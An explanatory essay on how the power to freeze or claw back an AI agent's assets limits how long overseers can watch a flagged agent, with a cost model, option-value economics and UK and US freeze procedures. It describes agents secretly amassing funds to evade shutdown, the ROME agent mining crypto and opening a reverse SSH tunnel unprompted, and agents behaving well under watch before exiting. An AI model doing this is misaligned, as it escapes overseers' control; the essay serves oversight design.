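# How the power to freeze or claw back assets limits how long an AI agent can be watched

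## Why the power to freeze limits the time for watching

AI agents are programs, usually built around a large language model, that carry out tasks on their own. They browse websites, run code, send messages and, more and more, make payments. A company that lets an agent spend money can assign it particular accounts and monitor what passes through them. Sometimes the monitoring reveals that the agent is gathering money or other assets in an account that nobody assigned to it. An agent marked for review for this reason is called a *flagged agent*. Whoever oversees it, whether the company that runs it, a payment firm or a public authority, has to choose between watching for longer and acting now.

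Cutting the agent off can be a mistake, and so can continuing to watch it. The agent may be harmless. Perhaps it opened a second account because a supplier would not take payment from the first, and cutting the agent off would disrupt any work that depended on it. Or the agent may be building a reserve that its overseers cannot touch, which it could use to rent computers, pay people or keep running after an order to stop. Overseers cannot tell which from the money alone. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, a position paper on new kinds of AI harm, note that money helps with nearly any goal, so an agent may start collecting it even when its final goal is harmless.

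### What watching buys and what it puts at risk

The *observation window* is the time overseers spend watching a flagged agent before they act against it or clear it. A longer window gives them more evidence of the agent's purpose. After a week, they can better distinguish an agent that pays a supplier's invoice from its stray account from one that rents servers under a false name. Following the money can also reveal accounts that monitoring missed and people or companies helping the agent. Waiting also gives overseers time to clear harmless agents. If nine flags in ten were false alarms (an invented figure), overseers who acted on every flag at once would stop nine harmless agents for each harmful one.

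What overseers learn by watching an agent is useful only while they can still act on it. A *freeze* blocks any movement of an asset without taking it from its holder. Suppose an agent's money sits in an account that a bank can freeze as easily next month as today. The overseers then lose little by waiting. They forgo the chance to stop what the agent spends or does in the meantime, but they keep the same power over the remaining money and learn more about how to use that power. If the agent can instead swap the money within an hour for something nobody can freeze, each hour of watching carries a risk that the overseers will discover what the agent was doing only after there is nothing left to freeze.

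A holding is *within reach* while some identifiable person or institution can still freeze or recover it, and its move out of reach is an *exit*. A bank can lift a mistaken freeze the next morning, but overseers may have no way to undo a completed exit. The deadline for acting therefore depends on where an agent keeps its money. Two agents may look equally suspicious, yet overseers can watch one for weeks and have only a few minutes to act on the other, purely because their money is in different places. Calculating the deadline means comparing how long an exit takes with how long a freeze needs to take effect.

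If a freeze is so easy to lift, overseers may well be right to freeze first and investigate afterwards when an agent does unimportant work and has a single known account. But a freeze also alerts the agent, and it covers only the accounts that overseers have found, so an agent with others can start emptying them. It also stops the behaviour that would have shown what the money was for. If the agent was harmless, the missed payments hurt its customers and suppliers. These drawbacks are good reasons to keep watching while all the assets are firmly within reach, but they matter less as the assets get closer to moving out of reach.

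Even a dependable freeze saves only what the agent has not yet spent, so watching can still cost money. An agent with a daily spending limit of $500 can spend $3,500 in a week of observation, and freezing the account then protects only the rest.

A different objection is that the overseers can switch the agent off. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the overlap between the two technologies, points out that a wallet, the software an agent uses to hold and send cryptocurrency, automates payments but does not protect the agent from shutdown. Its operators can still turn off the servers. The objection is strong where they control every server the agent runs on, and the money then matters much less. It is weaker once the agent has used its money to place a copy of itself on a machine the operators don't know about, or to pay a person to carry on the work. Switching off the original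 does not recover that money or stop a copy that can still spend.

### Freeze, clawback, seizure and custody

*Freezing* an asset means stopping it from being moved, as when a bank blocks payments from an account after signs of fraud. The balance still belongs to the customer. *Clawback* means recovering an asset after someone has transferred it, as when a shopper whose parcel never arrived gets the card company to pull the payment back from the shop. In a *seizure*, an authority takes the asset itself, as when police take cash they find in a suspect's car. *Custody* means holding an asset for someone else. A solicitor who keeps a house buyer's deposit until the sale goes through has custody of it and can refuse to hand it over early.

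Freezing, clawback, seizure and custody affect the time for watching in different ways. A freeze has to take effect before the money leaves. A reliable clawback gives overseers longer to watch, because they can let a suspicious transfer go through, see who receives it and still get the money back. Seizure takes the asset from the agent permanently, or at least until a court returns it, so it is a poor tool for an overseer who is still unsure. Custody determines whom overseers must ask to take these steps.

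Custody of cryptocurrency depends on the *private key*, the secret number that authorises transfers from an address. Some people leave their keys with a custodian, a company that makes transfers on their instruction and can refuse to make one. An agent that has the key itself can transfer coins without anyone's consent. Keys are also easy to copy, since a key is only a number, and any copy works. If the agent has already read a key, an overseer who takes it back regains control of the coins only by moving them to a new address, under a key that the agent has never seen.

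An agent's assets can take four main forms:

- Money in a bank or payment account sits with an institution that can refuse to pay it out.
- A *stablecoin* is a token that a company issues and ties to a currency such as the dollar, and the issuer can often stop a particular address from sending it.
- *Permissionless cryptocurrency*, such as bitcoin or ether, has no issuer able to block a holder.
- An agent can also leave assets with an *intermediary*, a person or company that holds them for the agent or acts for it, and overseers must then work through that intermediary.

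### Three agents and their money

Agents have already mined cryptocurrency, received fortunes and given them away, though the best-known cases fall short of an agent building a secret reserve.

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by an Alibaba-affiliated team, describes the training of ROME, an agent for software work. During training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged traffic from the training servers that included attempts to probe the internal network and patterns typical of cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn coins by doing calculations for a payment network. The team first took this for an ordinary security incident, such as a misconfigured server or an outside break-in, but the alarms kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs. When the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their logs of the agent's actions, they found that the alarms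 coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The agent had diverted graphics processors to mining and, in one instance, opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside the cloud to an outside machine that lets someone outside get back in. It had not been prompted to do either, and neither was necessary for its tasks.

The ROME episode is a fair example of what observation can reveal, since the team needed repeated alarms and a comparison of logs before it suspected the agent rather than an intruder. It is weaker evidence of deliberate accumulation. The report's account of the incident includes no wallet address, no sum mined and nothing on who held the key to any coins. The team calls the behaviour an instrumental side effect of reinforcement learning, which leaves open whether the agent was seeking money at all. The account also lacks outside confirmation.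 When Axios covered the report in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, neither the researchers nor Alibaba immediately responded to its questions.

Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the artist and researcher Andy Ayrey connected to an X account, attracted far larger sums. In October 2024 an anonymous user, inspired by its posts, created a memecoin, a token whose price depends on the popularity of a joke. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the bot endorsed the coin, called GOAT, and that the coin's total value passed $500 million in little more than a week. Admirers sent tokens to a wallet in the bot's name. According to MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, the wallet's holdings peaked at $66 million.

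The accounts differ on whose wallet it was. Marino and Juels describe it as a wallet given to the agent. Ayrey said publicly that he controlled it and planned to move it to a legal entity, as The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* reported at the time. MDZ agrees with Ayrey, reporting that Ayrey made the token wallet, never gave the bot access to it, and later set up a foundation to manage the assets. The bot did ask publicly for money, partly to buy its own servers, and it promoted the coin repeatedly. That is closer to deliberately gathering assets than anything in the ROME report. But Ayrey had trained the bot on hundreds of pages of strange machine conversation and theory about runaway technology, so its posts about wanting freedom are weak evidence of a plan, and strangers made the coin and sent the tokens.

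Custody matters more than motive here in determining how long an overseer can watch the bot. If only Ayrey could sign a transfer, an overseer with Ayrey's cooperation could have studied the bot for months without risking the tokens. The bot may also have had a second holding on quite different terms. MDZ reports that the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin, and that Ayrey connected the bot to the wallet that received the gift.

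The AI agent Lobstar Wilde could move its own money. ForkLog reports that Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave it a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the Solana network's coin, in February 2026 and told it to turn the sum into $1 million. Strangers then created a token in the agent's name and gave it about 5% of the supply. When a user on X asked for 4 SOL to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent sent him all the tokens it had been given. It had meant to send about 52,000 but sent 52 million, according to Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*. DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* relays Pash's explanation that a session reset had wiped the agent's record of its own balance.

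Estimates of the loss range from about $250,000 in Finance Magnates to $450,000 in Marino and Juels. The recipient could reportedly sell the tokens for only about $40,000 because there were few buyers. The headline value of such a holding is therefore a poor guide to what an agent could do with it. Finance Magnates saw no indication that the transfer was reversed.

Lobstar Wilde was accumulating on Pash's instruction, in a wallet he had assigned, so it would not count as a flagged agent. The case is relevant because it shows how quickly assets can be lost. One mistaken transfer, with no thief or scheme behind it, put the tokens in someone else's hands. Wu (2026) writes in *Where AI meets blockchain* that payments agents make on a blockchain, the shared public ledger on which cryptocurrencies run, have "no undo button".

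### Financial access as a point of control

Peter Denton, who works in payments operations at the Bank of England, made the fullest case for using the payment system to restrain agents in a 2025 post on the blog where the Bank's staff publish their own views. The post, *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, starts from the control of advanced chips, which appeals to governments because chips are easy to detect, count and withhold, and come from few suppliers. Chip controls mainly affect the training of powerful models and have less effect on what a finished model does. To restrain finished models, Denton proposes control through money, which an agent can use to hire people, buy computing power to copy itself or pay for advertising. Like chips, money can be counted, and most of it moves through a small number of banks, card networks and messaging systems.

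Denton draws on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argue that such central institutions can both see what passes through them (the "panopticon effect") and block it (the "chokepoint effect"). For a flagged agent, these powers correspond to watching and freezing. In ordinary finance, one bank can usually do both.

His suggestions include a register of wallets that agents control, limits on the size and purpose of their payments, a procedure for escalating unusual transactions, and powers to deny service that are set up before an emergency. He calls the approach "reversible unhobbling". Unhobbling is the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's word for making a finished model more capable without much extra computing power, for instance by giving it tools. Access to money is one such tool, and an authority can grant it, withdraw it and, if the fears prove overstated,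 grant it again.

The restriction in this scheme is reversible, but a payment that has already gone out may not be. Denton does not say how long an overseer may watch before using the powers he describes. The case for a deadline combines his proposal with what is known about payments, asset recovery and the loss of control over AI systems. Two of his measures would allow a later deadline. Having the powers ready in advance shortens the time a freeze takes, and payment limits reduce what an agent can move or spend while overseers watch.

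Denton accepts that cryptocurrency poses an obvious difficulty, because an agent could hold a crypto wallet and trade under a pseudonym, outside the usual chokepoints. But he argues that most meaningful economic activity, such as buying supplies or hiring workers, still runs through regulated finance, so the agent will eventually have to exchange its coins for ordinary money at a business that authorities can supervise. He also expects decentralised networks to develop centres of their own, such as exchanges and stablecoin issuers. In his view, enforcement only needs to create enough friction to hold back undesired behaviour.

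Wu's evidence partly supports him. Agents do most of their business in stablecoins, above all USDC, because they need predictable prices, and stablecoins have issuers. But Wu also cites an experiment by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a bitcoin think tank with a stake in the subject, which put 9,000 open-ended monetary decisions to 36 language models. Of the answers about payments, 53% favoured stablecoins, and of those about long-term savings, 79% favoured bitcoin. The scenarios were hypothetical, and agents with real balances may behave otherwise. If they behave the same way, most of the money they spend can be frozen or clawed back, but most of the savings that get an agent flagged cannot.

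Control at the point of exchange also comes late. It can stop an agent from spending bitcoin through a supervised business, perhaps months after the coins went out of reach, but it cannot stop a seller from accepting bitcoin directly. Overseers may still see the agent's transactions clearly. Marino and Juels note that the amounts and addresses in blockchain transactions are generally public, so anyone can follow a known address whether or not anyone can block it. With bitcoin, overseers can therefore keep the panopticon and go on collecting evidence long after they have lost the chokepoint that let them act on it.

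## Calculating how long it is safe to watch

To set a deadline, overseers have to compare the value of what they would learn from another day of watching with the amount they might lose by waiting. The model below makes that comparison in dollars. Its inputs are all assumptions, not measurements of real agents. It illustrates which facts lengthen or shorten the deadline, and roughly by how much, but overseers cannot use it to set the deadline for a real case.

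### The model

Five quantities determine what a day of watching costs:

- V is the value of the holdings that are still within reach.
- λ (the Greek letter lambda) is the chance, on any given day, that the agent starts an exit.
- q is the chance that the exit finishes before a freeze can stop it. *Exit time* runs from the first visible step of an exit to its completion. *Response time* is how long overseers need to notice the exit, decide, make the request and have the freeze take effect. So q is the chance that response time exceeds exit time.
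- a is the daily inflow that lands out of reach straight away, such as customers' payments in bitcoin to an address that only the agent controls.
- h is the harm done by each dollar out of reach. If h is 2, a dollar that overseers can no longer freeze leads on average to $2 of damage.

One more day of watching then costs about

c = h(λqV + a)

The first term inside the brackets is the expected loss from an exit. The agent starts an exit with chance λ, and the exit succeeds with chance q, in which case V is lost. The second term is the money that ends up out of reach whatever the agent does with the rest.

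Against this cost stands the value of what overseers learn. The first days of watching usually teach the most, because the easy questions (who receives the payments, whether the supplier exists) get their answers early. The model therefore lets the daily value of information start at b₀ and shrink at a steady rate k:

b(t) = b₀e^(−kt)

Watching is worthwhile for as long as a day's information is worth more than the day costs. The total gain from watching for T days is (b₀/k)(1 − e^(−kT)) − cT, and it stops growing when b₀e^(−kT) has fallen to c. Solving for T gives the best length of the observation window:

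T* = (1/k)·ln(b₀/c)

The formula holds when b₀ exceeds c. Otherwise the first day already costs more than it teaches, and the window is zero.

Suppose the first day of information is worth $10,000 and k is 0.1, so that the daily value halves about once a week. The agent holds $500,000 within reach, h is 2, the daily chance of an exit is 2%, and nothing flows in out of reach. The window then depends on q alone:

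| Chance that an exit beats the freeze (q) | Cost of one more day (c) | Best window | Gain over acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $1,000 | 23 days | about $67,000 |
| 0.3 | $6,000 | 5.1 days | about $9,000 |
| 1 | $20,000 | none | none |

Every row has the same agent, balance and behaviour. Only the odds in the race between exit and freeze differ, and they change the deadline from three weeks to zero. The window reaches zero at q = 0.5, well before the race is hopeless. A wrong guess about q is also expensive. Overseers who believe q is 0.05 and watch for 23 days, when it is really 0.3, end up about $48,000 worse off than if they had acted on the first day.

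The formula simplifies by treating V and λ as constant. At q = 0.05, treating V as constant introduces little error, since the chance of a completed exit within 23 days is only about 2%. But the agent has about a 37% chance of starting one in that time, and overseers who see it start should freeze the assets immediately, so the window is the longest they should watch if nothing happens.

The hardest input to picture is b₀. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980), which studies firms that can build a factory now or wait for news, gives a rule for estimating it. A firm should commit only when the cost of delay exceeds the size of the possible mistake multiplied by the chance that the next period's news will reveal it. Suppose one flagged agent in five is harmful, freezing a harmless one does $125,000 of damage, and each day's evidence clears a tenth of the harmless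 agents still under suspicion. The chance of clearing the agent on the first day is then 8%, so b₀ is 8% of $125,000, or $10,000. The next day's evidence is worth less because it clears a tenth of a smaller group.

On the same figures, overseers who must act at once because the window is zero should freeze the agent. Freezing it immediately costs $100,000 on average, because four agents in five are harmless, while clearing it immediately costs $200,000 if a harmful agent would go on to move the whole $500,000 out of reach.

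### Reach already lost and reach about to be lost

The harder money is to freeze, the sooner overseers must act, but this holds only until the moment of exit.

If an agent swapped its $500,000 for bitcoin last month and holds the private key, the overseers can no longer freeze that money. V is now zero and the first term of the cost disappears, because watching for longer gives up no power that the overseers still have. Only new money counts. If $1,000 a day flows into the bitcoin address, a day of watching costs $2,000 and the window is 16 days. The window would be the same if the agent already had $50 million in bitcoin. The useful step is to cut off the inflow, perhaps by asking the customers to pay elsewhere.

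Freezing the money is most urgent just before an exit, when it is still possible but may soon not be. For example, suppose the original agent has $500,000 in a bank that would catch 19 exits in 20. The agent then opens an account at a cryptocurrency exchange and asks about withdrawal limits. If that raises the daily chance of an exit from 2% to 50%, the cost of watching for another day rises to $25,000 and it is no longer safe to keep watching, even though the bank is just as likely to catch an exit as before.

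An overseer with two such cases and one investigator should send the investigator to the agent with the bank account first. The agent holding bitcoin may be more alarming, and there may be good reasons to switch it off today, such as what it is buying. But its money can already no longer be frozen, so the risk of losing that ability is not a reason to act sooner.

### Shortening the response

Designers of physical security have long tried to make a barrier hold for longer (P) than it takes to detect an intruder (D) and react (R). Schwartau, a writer on computer security, writes this as P > D + R. In his example of a jewellery shop, the alarm detects a smashed window in about a second, but calling the police takes 20 seconds, and they take another 20 to analyse the call before anyone sets off. These times vary in practice, so a probability is more useful than a yes or no. *EASI* (Bennett,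 1977) presents a method from Sandia Laboratories, simple enough for a programmable pocket calculator, that estimates the chance that a response arrives in time to interrupt a given sequence of actions. For a flagged agent, that chance is 1 − q. Bennett notes that the method is only as good as the user's ability to identify the sequences that matter, so an estimate of q covers only the exits that overseers have thought of.

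Different remedies shorten the four parts of response time. Suppose exit times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 12 hours, so many exits are much quicker than average. An unprepared team might need 10 minutes to notice the exit, two and a half hours to decide what to do, and 80 minutes to find the right person at the bank and convince them the request is genuine. The freeze might then take 17 minutes to take effect. The total is 4 hours and 17 minutes, which gives a q of 0.3.

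Suppose the same team prepares on the day of the flag. It agrees which events will trigger a freeze and who can order one at night, and it sends the bank the account details and proof of its authority in advance. Deciding and requesting now take five minutes each. Noticing the exit and carrying out the freeze take as long as before, so the whole response takes 37 minutes, q falls to 0.05, and the window grows from 5 days to 23. On these assumptions, the preparation is worth about $58,000, the difference between the gains in the first two rows of the table.

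A team that wants to watch for longer therefore has more reason to prepare the freeze than a team that intends to act tomorrow, so preparation doesn't necessarily mean that overseers want to stop watching. Overseers have less control over the last part of response time, the institution's own delay, which differs widely between banks and stablecoin issuers. An agent can also shorten its exit time by preparing, such as by getting an exchange account approved in advance, so overseers need to revise their estimate of q whenever the agent opens a new route.

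### The economics of irreversible choice

The idea that keeping a choice open has a value of its own comes largely from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of land or preserve it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined a planned ring road around Paris that would have destroyed public forest. He showed that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

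Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, considers a planner who can develop a piece of land in either of two periods. Development is permanent. At the start of the second period, the planner learns what the land is worth developed and preserved. A planner who has preserved the land can then pick the better use, so the expected value of the second period is E[max], the average value of whichever use turns out better. A planner who commits to a use before learning this gets only max[E], the higher of the two uses' average values. E[max] is never smaller than max[E], and the difference between them is the option value.

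The $100,000 in the example above is this difference. Overseers who must choose today lose $100,000 on average, while those who learn the truth when they can still freeze lose nothing, because they avoid both the mistaken freeze and the missed one. The model spreads that sum over time, since b₀ divided by k is also $100,000. Traeger (2014) separates the value of learning if the option survives from the net value of keeping the option open. In the example with q at 0.05, these correspond roughly to the $90,000 of information gathered in 23 days and the $67,000 left after the cost of watching.

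Fisher also observes that postponing a decision has value only if the decision-maker will learn more, and that learning has value only if the decision can still change. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, likewise makes the opportunity to learn a condition of option value in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis. Overseers who cannot learn anything more about an agent have no reason to keep watching it, however safe the money is. Once the money is gone, new information can no longer help them decide whether to freeze it, though it can still help them decide whether to shut the agent down or whom to warn.

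Preserving a forest keeps the choice open, and the nearest equivalent for a flagged agent seems to be a freeze, because an exit is permanent and a freeze usually is not. Overseers who followed the theory would therefore freeze first and learn afterwards. But this depends on the original model's assumption, noted by Fisher and Hanemann (1985) in *Quasi-Option Value*, that information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. Some evidence about an agent does arrive that way, such as a supplier's reply to an enquiry or a company register's information about a payee. But a freeze cuts off the evidence that comes from watching the agent spend, which may be the most informative. The case for freezing early is stronger when more of the evidence would arrive anyway.

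### How much evidence is enough

The economics gives a value for waiting but no procedure for weighing evidence as it comes in. Wald (1945) described one in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*. The investigator first decides what risk of each kind of error is tolerable, then collects cases until the accumulated evidence is strong enough to choose. In an ordinary test, the investigator fixes the number of observations beforehand.

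*AgentAssay* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, sets out the rule for an agent that should pass 90% of its trials but may have slipped to 80%. The same numbers can describe a flagged agent if a harmless agent does something suspicious on one day in ten and a harmful one on one day in five. The overseers keep a running score, the logarithm of how many times more likely the agent's record is if it is harmful than if it is harmless. A suspicious day adds 0.69 to the score and a clean day subtracts 0.12. If the overseers accept a 5% risk of freezing a harmless agent and a 10% risk of clearing a harmful one, they freeze the agent when the score reaches 2.89, clear it when the score falls to −2.25, and keep watching in between.

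On these figures, it takes 20 clean days in a row to clear an agent, or five suspicious days in a row to freeze it. A 23-day window is just long enough to clear an agent, but with a five-day window the overseers will probably reach their deadline with the score still between the two thresholds. They then have to choose the less harmful mistake on the evidence they have. A different test of the same evidence wouldn't solve this, because Wald's needs the fewest observations on average of any test with the same error rates. They need either more informative evidence, such as an explanation from the supplier, or a faster freeze.

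Real evidence about agents does not divide neatly into independent days. *E-valuator* (2025) describes a sequential test that runs at each step of an agent's work and limits false alarms without assuming that the steps are independent. *Learn then Bet* (2026) applies a related rule to the decision to intervene. One of its example monitors reacts when a run reaches 100 steps, or when the agent uses more than 512 tokens (units of text) to repeat an action. The paper's guarantees cover false interventions and detection, but not what an intervention achieves. That depends on the application, and for a flagged agent it depends heavily on whether the money is still there.

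*Balancing Suspense and Surprise* (2016) models the risk of losing the chance to act. A decision-maker must reach a conclusion before a harmful event that may never happen, and after each observation chooses when to make the next. The best gap between observations balances the information gained against the chance that the event happens first. A team watching a bank account might therefore check it daily, then hourly once the agent opens an exchange account. In this model, the right moment to stop observing depends on the context as well as on what the decision-maker believes.

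### Three objections

**The agent may behave well because it is being watched.** A harmful agent that knows about the monitoring can keep λ near zero until the overseers relax, then start an exit. As before, assume that one flagged agent in five is harmful. If a careless harmful agent has a 10% chance of starting an exit each day, the average across flagged agents is the 2% used in the example. After ten days without an exit, the chance that this agent is harmful falls from 20% to about 8%. If harmful agents are patient, the chance is still 20% after the same ten days.

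*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence that language models behave differently under observation and finds it mixed. Aranguri and Bloom found that models that mention being tested tend to behave more safely, and that this awareness made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse harmful requests more often. Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being evaluated reduced covert actions. Other researchers trained models on documents about how evaluations are designed, and the models then got safer test scores without ever mentioning a test. An agent's stated reasoning may therefore not reveal that it is behaving better because it is being watched. All these results concern tests, and an agent with real money under real monitoring could respond more or less strongly.

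Statistical theory also supports the objection. In quickest change detection, an observer tries to spot a change in behaviour as soon as possible while keeping false alarms rare. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025) and *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) study an opponent who works against the observer. In the discrete-time version, the opponent knows the limit on false alarms, and the stricter the limit, the more closely it makes its new behaviour resemble the old. Overseers who insist on almost never disturbing a harmless agent therefore give such an opponent more opportunity to act undetected.

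The best reply is to stop relying on λ and assume that a harmful agent will certainly attempt an exit during the watch, at a moment of its choosing. With q at 0.05, the expected loss is one-fifth of $50,000, or $10,000, which is small compared with the value of the information that watching could provide. With q at 1, the expected loss is $200,000, and watching is indefensible. Good behaviour doesn't affect how quickly an exit happens or how quickly a bank acts, so q is much harder to fake than λ. The agent can still choose the fastest route and the worst time for the overseers, such as a holiday weekend, so they should estimate q for that time rather than for a normal working day. They should also clear the agent on positive evidence, such as a genuine invoice, and give little weight to days without incident.

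**An agent can do harm by spending money while its bank could still freeze the account.** The model so far leaves out this spending. Adding daily spending, s, to the cost gives c = h(λqV + a + s). With q at 0.05, spending $500 a day shortens the safe watching window from 23 days to 16. At $4,500 a day the window is zero, even though the bank would still catch almost any attempt to move the money out of reach.

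The freeze still matters despite such spending, because overseers can often deal with it separately. A daily limit reduces s while leaving the rest of the balance in place, and the payments that get through are evidence of the agent's goals. The calculation's weak point is its single figure for h, because $500 spent on advertising does very different damage from $500 spent on a server for a copy of the agent. Overseers therefore have more reason to block particular kinds of payment than to trust an average.

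**A freeze can ruin a legitimate business.** Lifting a mistaken freeze may not bring back employees who missed their wages or a supplier who has found another customer. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) examines the same conflict in pollution policy, where irreversible damage is a reason to act early and irreversible spending a reason to wait. In its example, society can spend $2 billion now to end some emissions, or wait ten years and learn how harmful they are. Waiting is better by $87 million, but if the pollution clears at 1% a year instead of 2%, acting now is better by $162 million. When both choices leave permanent damage, a modest change in the size of either harm can change which choice is better.

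In the model, information is more valuable when a mistaken freeze does more damage. If freezing a harmless agent does $250,000 of damage instead of $125,000, b₀ doubles to $20,000 and the window grows by a week, to 30 days with q at 0.05 and 12 days with q at 0.3. With q at 1 the window is still zero, but freezing is no longer cheaper than clearing the agent, since both cost $200,000 on average. If a mistaken freeze did any more damage, overseers who had no time to watch would do better to clear the agent and accept the risk.

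So the objection can defeat the case for a freeze, at least in its bluntest form. The reply is to make a mistaken freeze less damaging. Pindyck considers a policy that society can partly reverse, recovering some of what it spent. A freeze can work similarly if it exempts wages and payments to known suppliers and lapses after a few days unless someone renews it. If these limits cut the damage from $250,000 to $50,000, b₀ would be $4,000. The window would shrink to 14 days with q at 0.05 and to zero with q at 0.3, because overseers have less reason to delay a freeze that does little harm if they are wrong.

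## Bank and payment accounts

A freeze that exempts wages and lapses after a few days is easiest to arrange at a bank, because the bank makes every payment itself and can refuse one payee while paying another. Overseers can therefore safely keep watching a bank balance, without stepping in, more often than any other holding an agent might have. But money can leave some accounts in seconds, and many of the powers to stop it apply only to suspected crime.

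### Who can stop the money, and how fast

The bank can act fastest. Its software checks each payment before the money leaves and can hold one faster than a person can read the alert. Most of the delay comes before the bank acts. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), a yearly summary of internet crime complaints, banks' policies on recovering money vary, and customers should know what help their bank will give.

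A payment firm, such as one that processes card payments for online shops, can act about as quickly on money it still holds. Suppose an agent sells designs online, and the firm collects $3,000 from customers during the week and pays it into a bank account on Friday. The firm can withhold the money until Friday if its terms allow, but after that only the bank can freeze it. A freeze that overseers have arranged with one bank also won't cover money the firm sends to an account at another.

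Police and financial intelligence units, the national offices that collect banks' reports of suspicious transactions, usually act through the bank. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* describes how this works when a fraud victim has sent money to an American account. If the case meets the FBI's criteria, a specialist team sends the transaction details to a contact at the receiving bank, asks for a freeze and waits for the bank's reply.

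A court order takes more preparation, but the bank has to obey it. British police can apply for an account freezing order on the money in a particular account. The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds* attributes the growing use of these orders to their speed, low cost and lower standard of evidence. After freezing the money, police can go on to seize it. 5SAH's *Account Forfeiture Order Notices* (2021), a note from a barristers' chambers, explains that a senior officer can give notice of forfeiture and must allow at least 30 days for anyone to object in writing. A court can also forbid a named person to move assets, which matters more when people hold assets for the agent.

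### The name on the account

Banks have to check who their customers are, and an AI agent has no legal identity of its own. A human or a company therefore normally holds the account an agent uses, and overseers should find out early who it is.

If the account belongs to the company that runs the agent, the company can tell the bank to withdraw the agent's login, lower the payment limits or stop all payments. As the bank's customer, it doesn't need to prove that anyone has done anything wrong. It can also watch the account by reading the statements.

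If the account belongs to a freelancer the agent hired, the bank takes instructions from the freelancer. It will not normally show the overseers the balance or block a payment just because they are worried. The overseers need the freelancer's help, or evidence that would persuade the bank or the police to act. Without either, they may know the account exists but be unable to see the money moving through it.

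A bank has its own reasons to block an account opened with false documents once it learns of the deception, but the overseers may never have heard of the account. Identity checks are not a complete safeguard. An issue of the UK Financial Intelligence Unit's magazine, *SARs in Action*, included an article on the use of AI to bypass these checks.

### Rules that already let investigators wait

British law has a procedure for holding a suspicious payment while investigators decide what to do. A bank risks committing a money-laundering offence if it makes a payment that it suspects involves the proceeds of crime. To protect itself, it can report the suspicion to the UK Financial Intelligence Unit (UKFIU) and ask for consent to proceed. Bankers call this request a DAML, short for "defence against money laundering".

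Section 335 of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* gives the authorities seven working days to refuse consent to a payment, counting from the first working day after the report. If the bank hears nothing by then, it may treat this as consent. A refusal starts a 31-day moratorium, during which the bank still lacks consent. After that, the bank may make the payment unless the police have obtained another order.

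Under Section 336A of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, a court can extend the original 31-day moratorium by up to 31 days at a time, to a maximum of 186 extra days. Suppose a bank reports an agent's payment on Monday 2 November 2026. The authorities have until Wednesday 11 November to refuse it. If they refuse on that last day, the moratorium runs to 11 December, and six full extensions would extend it to 15 June 2027, more than seven months after the report.

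To get each extension, a senior officer has to satisfy the court that the investigation is unfinished, that investigators are pursuing it diligently and quickly, that they need more time, and that the extension is reasonable. The test resembles Fisher's condition that postponing a decision has value only if the decision-maker will learn more. Overseers could ask the same questions before extending an observation window.

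Most requests are decided well before the limit. CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026), a legal regulator's summary of the official figures, gives an average of 2.8 days for a decision in the year to March 2025. IPA's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026), from a newsletter for insolvency practitioners, puts the number of requests that year at 57,666. The Paypers reports that these requests led to 2,048 freezing, forfeiture and similar measures, or about one for every 28 requests, and that police applied only 151 times to extend a moratorium.

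This procedure is very useful against a flagged agent because the payment cannot finish until the authorities decide or their time runs out. A decision that takes 2.8 days can therefore still stop an exit that would otherwise take an hour. The procedure works only if the bank becomes suspicious before it pays. The Paypers reports that the threshold for needing consent rose from £250 to £1,000 and then, in July 2025, to £3,000, so an agent that moves its money in small amounts may never cause a bank to ask for consent.

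The procedure is also hard to hide. Banks try to avoid *tipping off*, which means letting the holder learn of a coming freeze in time to move the assets. But an agent whose £20,000 payment has been pending for four days can guess why, even if the bank's staff say nothing.

Banks also tend to close suspicious accounts, which can be worse for overseers than leaving them open because the bank then has to send the balance somewhere. AMLP Forum's *UKFIU publishes March 2025 SARs Reporter Booklet* (2025) summarises a case in which a business account handled £10 million a year, including payments to buy or sell cryptocurrency and a £50,000 transfer linked to fraud. The bank asked for consent to end the relationship with the customer. The UKFIU refused and passed the case to law enforcement, and investigators uncovered a larger fraud network.

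American investigators can ask a bank to keep a suspicious account open so that they can watch it. Civic Research Institute's *When Law Enforcement Requests That a Suspicious Account Remain Open* (2007) explains that they do this because a customer who loses the account will probably move the money to an offshore institution that investigators cannot monitor. *Requests by Law Enforcement for Financial Institutions to Maintain Accounts* (2007), guidance from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), tells banks to get the request in writing, with its purpose, which can be monitoring, and its duration. A request can last no more than six months, but investigators can make another when it expires.

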